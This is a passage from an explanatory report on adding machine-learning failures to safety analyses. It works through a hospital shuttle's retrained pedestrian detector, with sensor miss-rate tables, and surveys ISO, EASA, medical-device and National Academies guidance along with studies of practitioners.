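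They strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a structure it lacked. Many liked FMEA's fixed order, from function to failure, effect, cause and detection. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what those people could lose, and that it lists four ways a command can be unsafe. They could name failure modes easily but doubted they could find them all. They also noticed that FMEA did not prompt them to think about how people interact with the ML system.

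Most of the obstacles were organisational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk review can delay a launch. Some reviews were voluntary, and the people who found a risk often had no power to get it fixed. One research manager described having a month to build a test dataset. A product manager thought companies would need to "hire an entirely new type of person". Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before they invested in it.

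Other obstacles were technical. One researcher found it very hard to get ML teams to write down a model of the whole system, which both methods need. Another pointed out that a large network has no clear internal boundaries, so an analyst can't easily list its functions. A third couldn't tell whether some harms were 10% or 90% likely, which makes FMEA's likelihood score close to a guess.

These are first impressions from people without safety training, most of them at large technology companies in North America. A carmaker with an established safety department would probably find the vocabulary easier and the networks harder. The study gives reasons companies might not adopt the methods but doesn't test whether the methods find hazards.

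### One retraining, followed through the model

The analysis also needs upkeep. Suppose the shuttle's developers add thousands of images of people under umbrellas and retrain the detector. Its average miss rate falls from 8.5% to 7.2%, and the developers want to install it on Monday.

Much of the safety model stays the same. This includes the hazards and their severity, the failure rates of the brakes and the controller, the lidar's miss rates and the share of pedestrians who appear in fog. Both sensors still have to miss a pedestrian before the shuttle fails to brake for her. The tree also keeps its broad failure modes, such as missing a pedestrian, detecting one late or detecting one who isn't there.

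The causes of the hazards may change with the new detector. It may have less trouble with umbrellas, but it might mistake the closed parasols outside the cafeteria for people. The team therefore has to repeat the part of the HAZOP that covers the detector and its data.

The engineer also needs new miss rates for each kind of weather. In this invented case, none of the added images shows fog:

| | Old detector | Retrained detector |
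|---|---|---|
| Camera misses in clear weather | 5% | 3% |
| Camera misses in fog | 40% | 45% |
| Camera misses on average | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| Both sensors miss | 0.845% | 0.927% |

The detector has improved on average, but the shuttle now fails to register about 10% more pedestrians than before.

Even the last figure assumes that the two sensors miss people independently within each kind of weather. Suppose the developers saved time by letting the lidar label the people in the new images. Anyone the lidar missed went unlabelled, and the network learned to treat them as background. If the camera misses 80% of the people whom the lidar misses in fog, both sensors miss 16% of pedestrians in fog instead of 9%, and the overall rate rises to about 1.6%. The camera's miss rate in fog can still be 45%, so the engineer will find the problem only if she compares both sensors' misses on the same pedestrians.

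Replacing the network doesn't change the requirement to start braking within half a second, but it may change what that requirement means for the detector. If the new network is larger and processes eight images a second instead of ten, half a second covers four images instead of five, so four misses in a row now use up all the time allowed. The engineer needs new video to estimate how often that happens. A monitor such as SafeML also needs new reference data and thresholds.

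This is a lot of work for one update, and the statistical evidence from earlier driving no longer counts in full. But the engineer can use the model to see what she doesn't need to redo. Without it, she would have to repeat everything or rely on the average.

Retraining will be routine for many systems. The National Academies want developers to keep running an "outer loop" in which they detect unfamiliar objects while a system is in use, collect data on them and retrain. They also want a separate verification team to gather its own data. If people labelled that team's images by hand, the team would have a good chance of finding the lidar's influence on the training set.

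### When the supplier keeps its data private

If the hospital's shuttle builder buys the detector, it may receive only a network and one recall figure. The builder's engineer can still define failures at the detector's output, connect them to hazards and test the detector herself. But she can't trace a missed detection to the training data, and she may not learn of an update until the shuttle behaves differently.

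She also can't be sure that her test images are new to the network. Suppose the detector misses 10% of unfamiliar pedestrians but only 1% of those it trained on. If half of a public test set was in the training data, she will measure a miss rate of 5.5%. Recording her own images at the hospital avoids this.

A purchase contract could require the supplier to report errors separately for each weather condition, list known triggering conditions and announce every retraining. If the supplier refuses, the engineer has to assume a pessimistic miss rate and rely more on the lidar, a lower speed or a ban on driving in fog.

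The problem is greater with language models, which few vehicle makers train themselves. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* separates upstream assurance, at the model provider, from downstream assurance, in the vehicle. It treats aligning a model with human values as an upstream problem that downstream measures can reduce, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 covers alignment in only a few short sections. According to ISO, the specification covers a vehicle's interactions with outside AI but not how that AI is developed. A carmaker that calls a model on a provider's servers therefore has to analyse what a wrong answer could do, without guidance written specifically for how the provider should build the model.

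### Road vehicles: a low rating does not settle the matter

ISO 26262 rates the risk of a malfunction by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). The highest combinations receive the strictest safety level, D, and the lowest receive only "QM" (quality management), which requires no special safety measures. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that some developers wrongly take QM to mean that a component can't cause any kind of hazard.

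Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, use the example of a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. Learned perception checks whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go just when she needs to steer. The team rated this event QM (quality management) under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. Their analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same event could cause severe injuries and that drivers could normally, but not always, control it. Given those findings, ISO 21448 requires a closer assessment of the remaining risk.

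The criterion for accepting that risk can be qualitative or quantitative. One option is a "positive risk balance", in which the safety benefits outweigh any new risks. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that their example fails its criterion and give no measured error rate, so the example illustrates the procedure but does not establish how dangerous the function is.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the vehicle's hazard analysis to these two standards but has its own clause on safety analysis of the AI system, including analysis based on test results. Other clauses cover limiting wrong outputs, choosing metrics and thresholds, and approving a retrained model, and an annex gives an example of STPA. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for every use of AI, so each project has to build its own argument. The specification discusses both numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. Some components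 need fewer documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* finds ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for its battery estimator, which has no complex sensors.

The specification is due for revision, and a stricter successor may follow. ISO is at an early stage of developing *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* as a full international standard with general requirements. On the same day in June 2026, ISO also began work on a report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases and on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

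### Other industries

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. It applies to all industries and describes risk factors and methods for using AI inside a safety function, and for using conventional safety functions to protect against an AI system's errors.

According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 of the planned specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 would add requirements on risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

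In aviation, Pai departed from convention by including an ML failure in his fault tree. In guidance published in 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to include the ML component in the safety assessment. At that time, the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE were still preparing a joint standard for developing and certifying such components. The National Academies note that the FAA generally gets involved early in a system's development, whereas the US road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end, when a new failure mode is more expensive to fix.

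ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to identify foreseeable hazardous situations and estimate the risk of each. An AI system's failure to detect a tumour belongs in that analysis if it could delay treatment. The American standards body AAMI published guidance in 2023 on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. Aviation and medical guidance changes quickly, so manufacturers should check for later editions.

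| Document | Do ML failures have to appear in the analysis? | Does it demand numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Yes, if they contribute to hazardous behaviour | It demands an acceptance criterion, which can be qualitative |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Yes, in the safety analysis of the AI system | It covers numerical targets but sets no general error rate |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (all industries) | No, it only describes methods | No |
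| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (all industries) | Open until publication | Open until publication |
| EASA guidance of 2024 (aviation) | Yes, in the system's safety assessment | It depends on the system and the severity of its failures |
| ISO 14971 (medical devices) | Yes, if they can foreseeably lead to harm | It demands risk estimates, which can be qualitative |

### What the National Academies want changed

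The National Academies present findings and a research agenda rather than formal recommendations. They compare a leading image classifier, which is 97% accurate, with a common target for safety-critical systems of at most one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times that limit. They conclude that existing ML methods alone can't meet the target, so engineers have to design a system that is safer than its ML components.

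The comparison is rough, because one figure measures wrongly labelled photographs and the other applies to a whole system, in which many wrong labels do no harm. Converting one into the other requires a failure model. For example, six components that each fail 3% of the time would meet the target if they failed independently and the system failed only when all six failed together (0.03⁶ is about 0.7 in a billion). But their failures may not be independent, since one bank of fog could affect most of them.

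The National Academies committee also argues that manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before wide use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents. An independent body would analyse crashes and near misses, and manufacturers would have to upgrade systems already in use to remove the causes. Developers would disclose their data sources, auditors would re-examine systems periodically, and graduate courses would teach ML and safety engineering together.

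Incident analysis would help most with the failure model, since it could reveal causes that no analyst had imagined and supply some of the missing failure rates. But calculating those rates would also require knowing how many pedestrians each system had encountered without incident.

### Inside one car company

Companies publish little about how they analyse ML failures. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial view, based on work with 21 practitioners at one established carmaker. Two of the paper's four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 open questions about testing automated driving, and five rated them from 1 to 5.

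The two highest-scoring questions, at 4.4 each, were about end-to-end systems, in which a network covers most of the path from sensor data to driving. One was how the choice between such a system and separate modules affects testing, and the other was how to argue that the testing is complete. Whether to trust simulations scored 4.2. Reusing safety evidence after frequent retraining and over-the-air updates scored 3.8, so carmakers also face the problem raised by the shuttle's Monday update.

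Explicit failure modelling is less useful for end-to-end systems, which are attracting interest. Without a separate detector in the fault tree, an engineer loses much of the detail that would help her choose a remedy.

Song and colleagues then searched 1,389 papers for help with the top two questions and selected 17. Sixteen covered generating dangerous test scenarios, and only one addressed completeness. The practitioners found most of the methods promising, but some needed simulations that the company's tools couldn't yet run. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers couldn't easily alter.

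One of the 17 methods, CoCoMagic, suits retraining well. It runs two versions of a driving system through the same scenarios and looks for changes to the scenarios that make one version break a rule of sensible behaviour that the other obeys. For the shuttle, such a rule might be that adding fog must never make it drive faster. The practitioners also confirmed from their own work that perception can miss part or all of a pedestrian when the colour of their clothes blends into the background.

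The study covers testing at one company, with five people rating the questions. It doesn't show how often carmakers put ML failures into fault trees or whether doing so has prevented accidents.

### When the effort is worthwhile

The first steps take little enough effort to be worth doing for almost any learned component. Suppose the shuttle also has a network that counts free seats for a passenger app. If it miscounts, someone has to wait for the next shuttle, and one line in the hazard analysis can record that. The line becomes important if the hospital later uses the count to check that everyone has left the shuttle after a fire. Abbaspour and colleagues' motorway example shows the risk of skipping this step because of a QM rating.

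Errors that could cause severe harm justify more work, especially where nothing else can catch them. One false alarm is enough to cause ghost braking, so the shuttle's phantom detections deserve close study even if they are rare. By contrast, the lidar catches most of the people whom the camera misses in clear weather. If the camera's clear-weather miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the joint miss rate would rise only from 0.845% to 0.89%, so measuring the camera's rate more precisely would not be worth the effort.

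The National Academies describe choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the resulting error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. A measurement is worth paying for if it could change that choice. If the hospital will park the shuttle in fog anyway, it has little reason to measure how often the camera misses pedestrians in fog. If patients need the shuttle in all weathers, the rate matters, but the site has only about ten pedestrians a day in fog. By the rule of three, it would take more than eight years to show that the shuttle fails to brake for fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. The hospital could instead pay an attendant to walk in front of the shuttle on foggy days.
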